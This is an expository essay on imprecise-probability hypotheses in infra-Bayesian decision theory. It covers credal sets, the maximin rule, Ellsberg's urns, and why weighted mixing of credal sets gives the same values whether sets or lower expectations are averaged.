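# Mixing imprecise-probability hypotheses, and how far the best action depends on the prior

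## What is an imprecise hypothesis, and how does an agent act on one?

In the Bayesian theory of learning and decision, a hypothesis is a probability distribution, which assigns a definite probability to everything that might happen. An imprecise hypothesis is a set of distributions and leaves open which of them is right. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied such sets for decades under the name of imprecise probability. More recently, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel made them the basis of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that learn and act in a world too complicated for them to model exactly. Such an agent will usually have several imprecise hypotheses and can mix them under a prior much as a Bayesian does, but it first needs a way to act on a single one.

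### Acting on a single distribution

A probability distribution $\mu$ over a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome $\omega$ a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to one. If a payoff $f$ is worth $f(\omega)$ when $\omega$ happens, its expected value is

$$E_\mu(f)=\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,f(\omega).$$

A Bayesian agent takes the action whose payoff has the highest expected value.

Usually the agent isn't sure which distribution is right, so it has several hypotheses $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ and a prior, a list of weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that sum to one and express how probable the agent takes each hypothesis to be before seeing any evidence. Averaging the distributions by these weights gives the precise mixture $\mu=\sum_i w_i\mu_i$. Suppose a coin is either fair (weight 3/4) or lands heads 80% of the time (weight 1/4). The mixture gives heads a single probability, 57.5%, so a bet that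 pays 100 on heads is worth 57.5. The agent gets the same figure if it first values the bet under each hypothesis, at 50 and 80, and then averages those values by the same weights.

### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known argument against representing uncertainty with a single probability comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) presents it with two urns. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball from each. Bet A pays $100 if the ball from urn I is red, and bet B pays $100 if it is black. Bets C and D are the same bets on urn II. People usually value A and B equally, and C and D equally, but they value C less than A.

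No probability distribution fits these preferences. If $q$ is the probability of red from urn II, C is worth $100q$ and D is worth $100(1-q)$, so together they are worth 100. A and B are also worth 100 together, so C and D can't both be worth less than both A and B. This holds for any prior about urn II, because the argument doesn't assume that red and black are equally likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that the pattern is robust among many experimental subjects, but that some experiments find it rarer than its fame suggests. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the pattern without imprecise probabilities. They argue that people suspect whoever offers a bet has some advantage over them, and a precise model can include that suspicion.

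A better argument, put in its modern form by the philosopher James Joyce, concerns evidence. Someone who has watched a hundred tosses of a coin, about half of them heads, gives heads a probability of one half. Someone who has watched none gives the same probability, by symmetry. The Bayesian can correctly reply that the two would respond differently to the next toss, but this gives no reason to prefer betting on the well-tested coin now, as many people do.

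### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set $K$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible. Convex means that $K$ contains every average of its members, and closed means that it contains its own limit points. The lower expectation of a payoff is the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives it:

$$\underline{E}_K(f)=\min_{\mu\in K}E_\mu(f).$$

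With a maximum in place of the minimum, the formula gives the upper expectation.

For urn II, a credal set is a range for the probability of red, from $q_{\min}$ to $q_{\max}$. Kosoy works out that C is worth $100\,q_{\min}$ and D is worth $100\,(1-q_{\max})$. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, C and D are both worth 40. A and B are still worth 50, because the credal set for urn I has only one member. If the range runs from 0 to 1, C and D are worth nothing.

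Addition now behaves differently. C and D together pay 100 for certain, so the pair has a lower expectation of 100, yet the separate values sum to 80. A low share of red is worst for C, a high share is worst for D, and no distribution is worst for both. In general

$$\underline{E}_K(f+g)\;\ge\;\underline{E}_K(f)+\underline{E}_K(g),$$

and the two sides agree for every pair of payoffs only when $K$ has a single member.

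Ellsberg also had a one-urn version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses. Thirty marbles are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". To fit both preferences, a single distribution would have to make red both more and less probable than blue. The lower expectations of unit bets fit both, since they are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

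Requiring the set to be convex doesn't change the minimum expected value, because the expected value under an average of two distributions lies between their separate expected values. But it can lose other information. Suppose two events are independent with probability 1/3 each under one distribution, and independent with probability 2/3 each under another. Under the equal-weight average, each event has probability 1/2, so independence would require the probability of both to be 1/4, but it is 5/18. An agent that is sure the events are independent therefore can't express that with a convex set containing both distributions.

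The maximin rule is to choose the action whose lower expectation is highest. If $r_a$ is the payoff of action $a$, the agent picks

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\mu\in K}E_\mu(r_a).$$

*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example in which a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and the agent must choose one of six options.

| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
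|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

The maximin choice is option 5, the sure thing, but no probability of heads makes option 5 the best. A Bayesian takes option 2 if the probability of heads is below 0.4, option 3 if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 if it is higher.

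Unlike a Bayesian, a maximin agent can sometimes do better still by randomizing. Here, taking option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 yields 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails. No strategy guarantees a higher average, because when the probability of heads is 0.4, none of the six options is worth more than 2.4.

Mathematically, this is a two-player zero-sum game in which an opponent picks the distribution from $K$ that hurts the agent most. Kosoy stresses that the opponent is only a device for representing caution about the uncertainty that the agent can't quantify, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

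### When every precise hypothesis is false

So far the case for credal sets has rested on how people bet. A learner has a different reason to want them, because its precise hypotheses may all be wrong, a problem statisticians call misspecification. The standard convergence results for Bayesian learners assume that the prior includes the true hypothesis. An agent in the real world can't count on this. The world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complicated, so any complete model the agent could compute will get something wrong.

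A partial description can still be true. For example, in an endless sequence of bits, every even bit might copy the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule that the learner could compute. The copying rule makes half of the sequence perfectly predictable, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes how the universal predictor $M$, a mixture over all the hypotheses that computer programs can express, can fail to learn it. An adversary that uses $M$'s own predictions to choose the odd bits can make $M$ give the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many even positions. Part of the difficulty is that a precise hypothesis has to predict the odd bits too, and it loses weight for its failures there, however well it predicts the even ones.

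The corresponding imprecise hypothesis is the set of all distributions on which each even bit equals its predecessor with probability one. Under it, a bet that pays 1 if the fourth bit matches the third has a lower expectation of 1. A bet that pays 1 if the third bit is a 1 has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1. The odd bits can't be evidence against this hypothesis, because it doesn't constrain them.

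*Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), which calls such sets incomplete models, gives further examples. One specifies only that the next observation, out of 0, 1, 2 and 3, will be odd. Another gives each of three possible observations a probability of at least 0.1, which fits any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. A unit bet on any one of the three then has a lower expectation of 0.1 and an upper expectation of 0.8. The main theorem, as *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* summarizes it, covers any countable family of incomplete models that meets certain technical conditions. For such a family, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every model in the family that is compatible with the truth. This includes the copying rule, if it is in the family.

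### Hypotheses about acting

Unlike a forecaster, an agent affects what it observes through its actions, so its hypotheses have to cover what would happen under different ways of behaving. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that fixes the agent's next action given the history of actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next observation for each history and action. Together, a policy and an environment determine one distribution over complete histories.

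An imprecise hypothesis $\Lambda$ returns a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of distributions over histories for each policy $\pi$. The simplest way to build one is to start with a set of environments, let each of them interact with $\pi$, and take the closed convex hull of the distributions that come out. With a utility function $U$ on histories, the maximin rule becomes

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\Lambda(\pi)}E_\nu(U).$$

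Kosoy gives a toy case in which a program sets a city's traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but they divide these trips unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, depending on the weather, the films showing and even the light settings. A hypothesis fixes two numbers, the average total of leisure trips and the average traffic on a road that crosses both routes. Its credal set contains every distribution with those averages. The program can learn the two numbers from experience, and it picks settings that still work however the residents divide their trips.

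The rule ranks whole policies, which matters when an agent faces a series of bets. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets, offered one after the other, on a coin of entirely unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails; the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each has a lower expectation of −10, so an agent that judged each bet in isolation would refuse both and give up a certain gain of 5. Among the policies, accepting both has the highest lower expectation, 5, compared with 0 for refusing both and −10 for accepting just one. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he acknowledged in an erratum that some rules do, after other philosophers pointed this out.

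### Why plan for the worst?

The main objection to the maximin rule is that an agent with no idea which distribution in $K$ is right has no more reason to expect the worst than the best. In an investment example from Denœux (2018), *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, one stock pays 37, 25 and 23 across three economic scenarios, and another pays 22, 76 and 25. An investor who knows nothing about the scenarios and follows maximin buys the first stock because its worst payoff is 23 rather than 22, even though the other stock pays 51 more in the second scenario. Troffaes adds that the rule usually singles out one option even under complete ignorance, where one might expect several to remain open.

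There are other rules, and on Troffaes's coin several of them give different answers:

- Maximality: discard an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in $K$. Options 1, 2, 3 and 5 survive.
- E-admissibility: keep the options that, in the wording of *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022), are "optimal for at least one of the models in the credal set". These are 1, 2 and 3.
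- Interval dominance: discard an option if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. Only option 4 goes.
- The Hurwicz criterion: score each option by $\alpha$ times its worst value plus $1-\alpha$ times its best, where $\alpha$ is a "pessimism index". Maximin is the case $\alpha=1$.
- Minimax regret: choose the option whose largest possible shortfall, compared with the best option in hindsight, is smallest.

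Each of these rules has a problem. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance can permit several options without settling which one the agent should take. Under minimax regret, adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. When Denœux adds a stock that pays 0, 100 and 0, the recommendation switches from one of the old stocks to another. The Hurwicz criterion has some theoretical support, because Arrow and Hurwicz showed that, under some plausible axioms, choice under ignorance can depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs. But their theorem doesn't determine $\alpha$, and it allows $\alpha=1$.

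The defence of maximin rests on the guarantee it gives, which doesn't require the worst case to be likely. Let $v^*$ be the lower expectation of the policy that the rule selects. If the true distribution is anywhere in that policy's credal set, the agent's expected utility is at least $v^*$, and no other policy has a higher guarantee on the same information. Planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee. A learner whose hypotheses are only partly informative would naturally want this guarantee, since it secures whatever the known part of the world can secure. Maximin is also less pessimistic than it sounds, because it takes the minimum over expected values rather than outcomes. An agent that knows a coin is fair therefore doesn't plan as though every toss will go against it.

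However, the guarantee holds only if the truth lies in $K$. If the agent widens $K$ to be safe, the bound falls, all the way to zero for the bets on urn II. The defence also doesn't show that everyone should want a guarantee, and an investor who would give up that one point for a chance at 76 isn't making a mistake.

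## How are imprecise hypotheses mixed, and do the two methods agree?

Instead of widening one credal set to be safe, an agent can keep several narrower sets and give each a prior weight, as a Bayesian does with single distributions. The agent can average the sets and then value an action, or value the action under each set and then average the values. For a Bayesian, the two methods give the same result. They also agree for credal sets when the agent scores actions by lower expectation, even though a lower expectation involves a minimum, and the minimum of a sum is often larger than the sum of the minimums. For some other ways of scoring an action, the order matters.

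### Two ways to mix

Suppose the agent has credal sets $K_1,\dots,K_n$ with prior weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$. Expectation-based mixing leaves the sets alone and averages their lower expectations:

$$\underline{E}_w(f)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{p\in K_i}E_p(f).$$

Set-based mixing builds a new set first. Pick one distribution from each $K_i$, average them by the weights, and collect every distribution that can come out:

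$$K_w=\Big\{\sum_i w_i\,p_i \;:\; p_i\in K_i \text{ for every } i\Big\}.$$

The agent then values a payoff by its lower expectation over $K_w$.

For example, suppose one of two people filled an urn with red and black balls. Under hypothesis $H_1$ the first person filled it, and the chance of drawing red lies in $[0.2, 0.6]$. Under $H_2$ the second person did, and the chance lies in $[0.5, 0.9]$. The agent gives the two hypotheses equal weight. A bet on red pays 1 if the ball drawn is red, and a safe act pays 0.32 whatever happens.

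Under the expectation-based method, the bet is worth 0.2 under $H_1$ and 0.5 under $H_2$, which averages to 0.35. Under the set-based method, the agent first averages the chances of red. The smallest chances, 0.2 and 0.5, average to 0.35, and the largest, 0.6 and 0.9, average to 0.75. Every value in between is also a possible average, so $K_w$ is the range $[0.35, 0.75]$ and the bet is again worth 0.35.

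| Payoff | Lower expectation under $H_1$ | Lower expectation under $H_2$ | Average | Lower expectation over $K_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if red | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 if black | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Safe act | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

So the agent bets on red, although it would take the safe act if it were sure of $H_1$. Mixing has not changed the amount of imprecision, since the mixed range is 0.4 wide, like both original ranges.

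When maximin is viewed as a game, the opponent can choose any distribution from each credal set but can't change the prior weights on the hypotheses. If someone bets on red, the opponent chooses a probability of red of 0.2 from the first set and 0.5 from the second. It can't put all the weight on $H_1$, which would lower the bettor's expected payoff further.

Some authors use "mixture" for the unweighted union as well as the weighted version. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call the weighted version a "classical mixture" and the unweighted one a "Knightian mixture". For the urn, the unweighted union is the range $[0.2, 0.9]$, which makes the bet worth only 0.2, so a reader who confuses the two chooses the wrong action.

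### Why they agree

Take any payoff $f$ and any member $\sum_i w_ip_i$ of $K_w$. Expected value is linear in the distribution, so the expected value of $f$ under this member is $\sum_i w_iE_{p_i}(f)$. Finding the lower expectation over $K_w$ therefore means making this sum as small as possible by choosing $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Each $p_i$ appears in only one term, and choosing it puts no restriction on the others. The weights aren't negative, so the whole sum is smallest when each term is:

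$$\min_{\mu\in K_w}E_\mu(f)=\min_{p_1\in K_1,\dots,p_n\in K_n}\sum_i w_iE_{p_i}(f)=\sum_i w_i\min_{p_i\in K_i}E_{p_i}(f)=\underline{E}_w(f).$$

This doesn't conflict with the bets on Ellsberg's urn II being worth more together than separately. Those bets must share one distribution, whereas the mixture has only one bet and a separate distribution for each hypothesis, so each minimum can be taken independently.

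This shows that the two methods give every payoff the same value. It does not settle whether $K_w$ is the only credal set that gives those values. If another credal set also gives them, a decision rule that uses more than lower expectations might treat the two sets differently.

$K_w$ is a credal set. It is convex because averaging two of its members amounts to averaging the distributions picked from each $K_i$, and each $K_i$ is convex. With finitely many outcomes, each $K_i$ is closed and bounded, so $K_w$ is closed.

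Now suppose some distribution $\nu$ lies outside a credal set $K$. A standard theorem of geometry says that a flat surface can separate a point from a closed convex set that doesn't contain it. A flat surface in the space of distributions corresponds to a payoff with a threshold, so there is a payoff $f$ with

$$E_\nu(f)<\min_{\mu\in K}E_\mu(f).$$

In the urn, a 30% chance of red lies outside $[0.35, 0.75]$, and it gives the bet on red an expected payoff of 0.3, below the lower expectation of 0.35. The members of $K$ are therefore exactly the distributions that give every payoff at least its lower expectation, so two credal sets with the same lower expectations have the same members.

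Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, describe this one-to-one match for finite outcome spaces and add a useful converse, which they credit to Huber. Suppose a rule for valuing payoffs has three properties:

- A sum of two payoffs is worth at least the sum of their values.
- A payoff that is at least as good in every outcome is worth at least as much.
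- Multiplying a payoff by a non-negative number, or adding a constant to it, does the same to its value.

Then some set of distributions has exactly those values as its lower expectations. A weighted average of rules with these properties also has them, so Huber's theorem guarantees that expectation-based mixing corresponds to some credal set. The calculation above shows that this set is $K_w$.

The two methods match only if they use the values of all payoffs. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* points out that bets on single events aren't enough. For example, suppose the corners of one credal set are all six ways of assigning the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the corners of another are only $(1/6, 1/3, 1/2)$, $(1/2, 1/6, 1/3)$ and $(1/3, 1/2, 1/6)$. The probability of each outcome ranges from 1/6 to 1/2 in both sets, so a bet on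 any event has the same lower expectation in both. But a payoff of 0, 6 and 12 on the three outcomes has a lower expectation of 4 in the larger set and 5 in the smaller one. An agent that averaged only the lower probabilities of events would miss this difference. The problem doesn't arise with two colours of ball, because every payoff is then a constant plus a multiple of a bet on red or black.

The same equivalence holds in Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, where the members of a set can be slightly more general than distributions. Aryal and colleagues describe each member as a distribution $\mu$ with a scale factor $\lambda\ge 0$ and an offset $b\ge 0$, which assigns a payoff $f$ the value $\lambda E_\mu(f)+b$. The offset accounts for value from outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. Mixing again means picking a member from each set and averaging them. The value of the average is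 still the average of the members' values, so the minimum splits as before.

The two methods agree, but they differ in how much computation and storage they need. Expectation-based mixing solves a separate, small minimization problem over each $K_i$ for every new payoff. Set-based mixing produces a set that the agent can reuse, but storing it can take a lot of space. A credal set with finitely many corners can be stored as a list of those corners, which is essentially what Aryal and colleagues do in their implementation. Mixing ten sets with three corners each gives up to $3^{10}=59{,}049$ candidates for the corners of the mixture, although many may be redundant. In the urn example, the four candidates are 0.35, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.75, and only 0.35 and 0.75 are ends of the range.

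When each hypothesis contains a single distribution, $K_w$ contains only the ordinary Bayesian mixture. To check that their program respects this, Aryal and colleagues simulated four problems with two slot-machine arms and compared a Bayesian agent with an infra-Bayesian one that held the same mixture of precise hypotheses. With matched random seeds, the two agents had identical regret and choice probabilities. Because the theory guarantees this result, the comparison mainly tests the code.

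### Some familiar credal sets are mixtures

In Ellsberg's one-urn problem, the urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. The credal set for this problem is a mixture of two hypotheses. The first, with weight 1/3, is that the marble drawn is red. The second, with weight 2/3, is that it is blue or yellow, with any distribution over those two colours allowed. A bet on "not red" is worth 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so it is worth 2/3 under the mixture.

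The same goes for the sensor whose reading is uniformly random 30% of the time. Mixing the uniform distribution over its three readings (weight 0.3) with the set of all distributions (weight 0.7) yields exactly the set of distributions that give each reading a probability of at least 0.1.

*Constructing Lower Probabilities* (2013) gives a general version of the Ellsberg case. Each hypothesis $y$ has a probability $p(y)$ and claims only that the outcome lies in some set $\Gamma(y)$. Under that hypothesis an event $A$ has a lower probability of 1 if it contains all of $\Gamma(y)$, and of 0 otherwise. Averaging gives

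$$\lambda(A)=\sum_{y:\,\Gamma(y)\subseteq A}p(y),$$

the total weight of the hypotheses that guarantee $A$. This is a formula Arthur Dempster published in 1967, and it became the basis of the theory of belief functions. So at least one well-established way of representing uncertainty already relies on weighted mixing, even if its users don't usually describe it as a prior over imprecise hypotheses.

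### Mixing the opinions of experts

Economists reached the same equivalence by a different route. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) gives the example of someone offered a share in a business that will fail badly if the globe warms by 3 to 4 degrees. She asks several experts how likely that much warming is within ten years. If each expert names one probability, she can take a weighted average, which statisticians call the linear opinion pool and trace back to Laplace. But careful experts may only be willing to give a set of probabilities. She could then average their sets, or she could ask what each expert thinks the investment is worth in the worst case and average the answers.

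Crès and colleagues prove that the two methods agree. Their proposition is more general than the equivalence above, because it also covers a set of priors. They also prove the converse, that if she follows the maximin rule and her valuations are always the weighted average of the experts' valuations, then her credal set must be the weighted mixture of theirs. The proof of the converse uses the uniqueness of the credal set.

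The experts therefore don't have to disclose their sets. Each can report a single number for the investment, but that number applies only to that investment. In the urn example, someone who hears "0.2" and "0.5" for the bet on red can work out 0.35, but can't tell that the bet on black is worth 0.25. She would have to ask the experts for new numbers.

Crès and colleagues suggest reading the weights as the probabilities that each expert is the one with access to the truth, though they stress that their model contains no notion of truth. On this reading, the agent is cautious about what each hypothesis leaves open but neutral about which hypothesis is right. In one of their examples, expert 1 is certain of state 1 and expert 2 is certain of state 2. One act yields 1 in state 1 only, a second yields 1 in state 2 only, and a third yields 0.5 for sure. With equal weights, all three acts are worth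 0.5, as they would be to any Bayesian. A decision maker who was also cautious about the experts, and allowed every possible weighting, would value the first two acts at 0.

If all the experts have the same credal set, every weighting produces that same set, so nobody could work out the weights from the agent's choices.

Instead of averaging the sets, the agent could keep only the distributions that every hypothesis allows. Crès and colleagues consider one expert who thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and another who thinks the reverse. The only distribution both experts allow gives each state a probability of one half, so the decision maker would have a precise belief that neither expert holds. Crès and colleagues object that her confidence would be "poorly justified", since each expert admits to being unsure. With equal weights, set-based mixing preserves the experts' uncertainty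 by giving state 1 a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

### What the agreement depends on

The proof that the two methods give the same values does not use convexity, so it also works if $H_1$ allows only the two chances 0.2 and 0.6, and $H_2$ only 0.5 and 0.9. The mixed set then has three members, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, and the bet on red is still worth 0.35. Without convexity, however, the values no longer determine a unique set. As Halpern and Pucella note, sets with the same convex closure (the smallest closed convex set around them) have the same lower expectations, so a maximin agent cannot distinguish the three chances from the whole range from 0.35 to 0.75.

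Such sets can lead to different choices under other rules. If the chance of heads on Troffaes's coin could only be 0.28 or 0.70, the two ends of the range, option 2 would be best at 0.28 and option 1 at 0.70. Option 3, which is best only in between, would no longer be E-admissible. Mixing a convex set with itself leaves it unchanged, but mixing a set that isn't convex with itself can add new chances. For example, mixing the pair of chances 0.2 and 0.6 with itself at equal weights adds 0.4, although the agent has learned nothing and its two hypotheses are the same.

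A more important requirement is that the distribution for each hypothesis can vary separately. Suppose an urn's share of red lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and a machine prints the colour of the ball on a ticket. Under the first hypothesis the machine works, and under the second it swaps the colours. With equal weights, a bet that the ticket reads "red" wins with probability one half whatever the share is, because the chances of "red" under the two hypotheses add up to 1. But mixing puts the chance in $[0.2, 0.6]$ under the first hypothesis and in $[0.4, 0.8]$ under the second, and values the bet at $(0.2+0.4)/2=0.3$. Both methods give 0.3, so they still agree, but neither takes into account that both hypotheses concern the same urn.

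An agent that knows about the link can keep it by reversing the order of the steps. It first averages over the machine's two states for each possible share, then takes the minimum over the shares. The result is never lower than the one from mixing, and here it is 0.5. The equivalence therefore doesn't justify splitting a problem into hypotheses in one way rather than another. When two hypotheses depend on the same unknown quantity, treating them as separate credal sets can make the agent more cautious than its information warrants.

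An agent may also have infinitely many hypotheses, with weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average still converges and the minimum splits as before. If a set has no exact minimum, the agent can pick, for each hypothesis, a distribution whose expected payoff is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the lower limit, and the total is then off by at most $\varepsilon$. With the weights above, ignoring all hypotheses after the tenth changes the value by at most $1/1024$, the weight that remains. If payoffs are unbounded, the sum can be infinite even when each hypothesis gives the action a finite value. For example, if the $n$-th hypothesis has weight $2^{-n}$ and gives an action the value $-2^n$, each hypothesis contributes $-1$ and the sum is minus infinity. An agent can't rank two actions that both have this value.

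### Credal sets that change with the policy

Troffaes assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so that one credal set serves for every option. For an agent that acts over time, each hypothesis $\Lambda_i$ gives a credal set $\Lambda_i(\pi)$ for each policy $\pi$. The agent can mix them one policy at a time:

$$\Lambda_w(\pi)=\Big\{\sum_i w_i\,p_i \;:\; p_i\in\Lambda_i(\pi)\text{ for every } i\Big\}.$$

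For any fixed policy, this construction is the same as the previous one, so both methods give every policy the same value and therefore have the same best policy.

Newcomb's problem shows how much the sets can vary. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent one, and a predictor has filled the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. In the version that Aryal and colleagues simulate, the transparent box holds \$1 and the opaque box holds \$10 or nothing. The predictor sees the agent's policy, which is a probability $x$ of taking only the opaque box. If its accuracy is $\alpha$, it fills the box with probability $x(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. The agent's expected reward is ten times that probability, plus the \$1 that it collects with probability $1-x$:

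$$10\big[x(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-x).$$

Taking one box for certain is worth $10\alpha$, and taking both for certain is worth $11-10\alpha$. Taking one box is therefore better when the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55, which matches the reported threshold.

Aryal and colleagues give their agent the predictor's exact accuracy. An agent could instead have two equally weighted hypotheses, one putting the accuracy between 0.5 and 0.7 and the other between 0.8 and 1. Taking one box then has lower expectations of 5 and 8, so it is worth 6.5. Taking both has lower expectations of 4 and 1, so it is worth 2.5. The worst case in each range is the least accurate predictor if the agent takes one box and the most accurate if it takes both, so no single choice of distributions gives the lower expectations for both policies.

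The agent has to choose one policy before it knows which hypothesis is true, and the best it can do in the mixture is 6.5. Averaging the best values under each hypothesis would overstate this. Under the first hypothesis, the best policy is to toss a fair coin between the two choices, which is worth 5.5 whatever the accuracy. Under the second, the best policy is to take one box, which is worth 8. The average is 6.75, which no policy achieves in the mixture.

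The averaging also has to apply to whole histories. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin always lands heads and another is that it always lands tails. With equal weights, the mixture assigns probability one half to two heads in two tosses and one half to two tails. Averaging the predictions separately for each toss would instead assign probability one quarter to heads followed by tails, which both hypotheses rule out.

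### Do other decision rules agree as well?

The lower expectations determine $K_w$, so any rule that takes a credal set as input gives the same answer whichever way the agent mixed the hypotheses. In the urn, maximality discards the safe act because the bet on red is worth at least $0.35-0.32=0.03$ more throughout $K_w$. E-admissibility also discards it, because the bet is better at every chance of red from 0.35 to 0.75. Interval dominance does too, because the bet's lower expectation is above the safe act's upper expectation.

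The agent could also apply the rule inside each hypothesis and combine the results afterwards. Whether this gives the same answer depends on the rule. It does for the Hurwicz criterion, a fixed blend of the lower and upper expectations, because upper expectations average just as lower ones do. With equal weight on the best and worst expectations, the bet on red scores 0.4 under $H_1$ and 0.7 under $H_2$, and the average, 0.55, is also its score over $K_w$.

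Rules that return a list of acceptable options are less well behaved, because mixing two hypotheses can favor an option that neither would recommend alone. In Troffaes's coin example, suppose the chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.35 under one hypothesis, where only option 2 is E-admissible, and between 0.68 and 0.70 under another, where only option 1 is. Mixing them with equal weights gives a range from 0.48 to 0.525, where only option 3 is E-admissible. No way of voting on the two lists could select option 3, since it is on neither. Averaging two precise hypotheses often leads a Bayesian to a similar compromise.

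Minimax regret gives a number instead of a list, but the number doesn't average correctly. Under a distribution $\mu$, the regret of action $a$ is how far it falls short of the best action for that distribution:

$$R_a(\mu)=\max_b E_\mu(r_b)-E_\mu(r_a).$$

The regret of betting on red is 0.32 minus the chance of red when that chance is below 0.32, and zero otherwise. Within $H_1$ the chance can be as low as 0.2, so the maximum regret is 0.12. Within $H_2$ it is at least 0.5, so the maximum regret is 0. These two maxima average 0.06. But over $K_w$ the chance of red is at least 0.35, so the maximum regret is 0.

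The safe act has a maximum regret of 0.43 by either calculation, so the agent takes the bet in both cases. With other numbers, the two calculations can lead to different choices. Suppose the safe act pays 0.5, and the chance of red lies in $[0.2, 0.5]$ under one hypothesis and is exactly 0.7 under the other, again with equal weights. Averaging the maximum regrets gives 0.15 for the bet and 0.10 for the safe act, so the agent chooses the safe act. Mixing the hypotheses first gives the range $[0.45, 0.6]$, where the maximum regret is 0.05 for the bet and 0.10 for the safe act, so the agent bets.

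Averaging inside the hypotheses can overstate the maximum regret over $K_w$ but never understate it. Regret contains a maximum over actions, so it is a convex function of the distribution, which means the regret under an average of distributions is at most the average of the regrets.

The two calculations compare the agent with different benchmarks. Averaging the regrets compares it with someone who knows which hypothesis is true, and who would switch to the safe act if the urn had few red balls. The regret over $K_w$ compares it with someone who knows only the averaged distribution and has to choose one action for both hypotheses. Either comparison can be reasonable, but an agent that minimizes regret has to choose between them before its prior weights can determine what it should do.

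## Should imprecise hypotheses be given probabilities at all?

The results on mixing take the prior weights as given. But an agent uses imprecise hypotheses because it can't put a probability on everything, so it isn't obvious that it can put one on each hypothesis. It could instead use no weights, or a range of them. One formula covers all three options, but they can lead to different actions.

### Averaging over hypotheses, assuming the worst within them

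Cole Wyeth, a researcher in universal artificial intelligence, raised this question about Kosoy's definitions after discussing them with Aram Ebtekar. He counted three levels of mixture. In the urn example, the innermost level is ordinary chance, since the draw is random even for someone who knows the share of red balls. The middle level is the credal set, and the agent plans for the worst share in it. The outermost level is the prior over who filled the urn, and the agent averages over it. Wyeth saw the point of the two inner levels. He found it strange to treat the choice between hypotheses as a matter of chance and then plan for the worst within each one. He had no precise objection, but he asked what could justify a probability distribution over hypotheses when the truth is too complicated for the agent to model.

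The problem is worse for imprecise hypotheses than for precise ones, because two credal sets can both contain the true distribution, while two different distributions can't both be true. For instance, a 55% chance of red lies in both $[0.2, 0.6]$ and $[0.5, 0.9]$. This overlap does no harm in the urn example, where only one person filled the urn. But a learner of bit sequences might have one hypothesis about the even bits and another about every third bit, and both could hold. The probabilities of two claims that can both be true can sum to more than one, so the prior weights can't simply be the probabilities that the hypotheses are true.

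### Where the weights could come from

Kosoy's main answer is to take the weights from a precise prior. The agent starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too demanding to compute with. It then coarsens each hypothesis by replacing it with a credal set that contains it and is easier to handle. The set keeps the original hypothesis's weight. This deals with the overlap between sets, because the weights belong to precise hypotheses that exclude one another. If two hypotheses coarsen to the same set, that set gets the sum of their weights.

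This also gives the mixture a clear meaning. Let the precise hypotheses be $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$, with weights $w_i$, and let each $K_i$ contain $\mu_i$. The smallest expected value in a set can't exceed the expected value under one of its members, so

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{p\in K_i}E_p(f)\;\le\;\sum_i w_iE_{\mu_i}(f).$$

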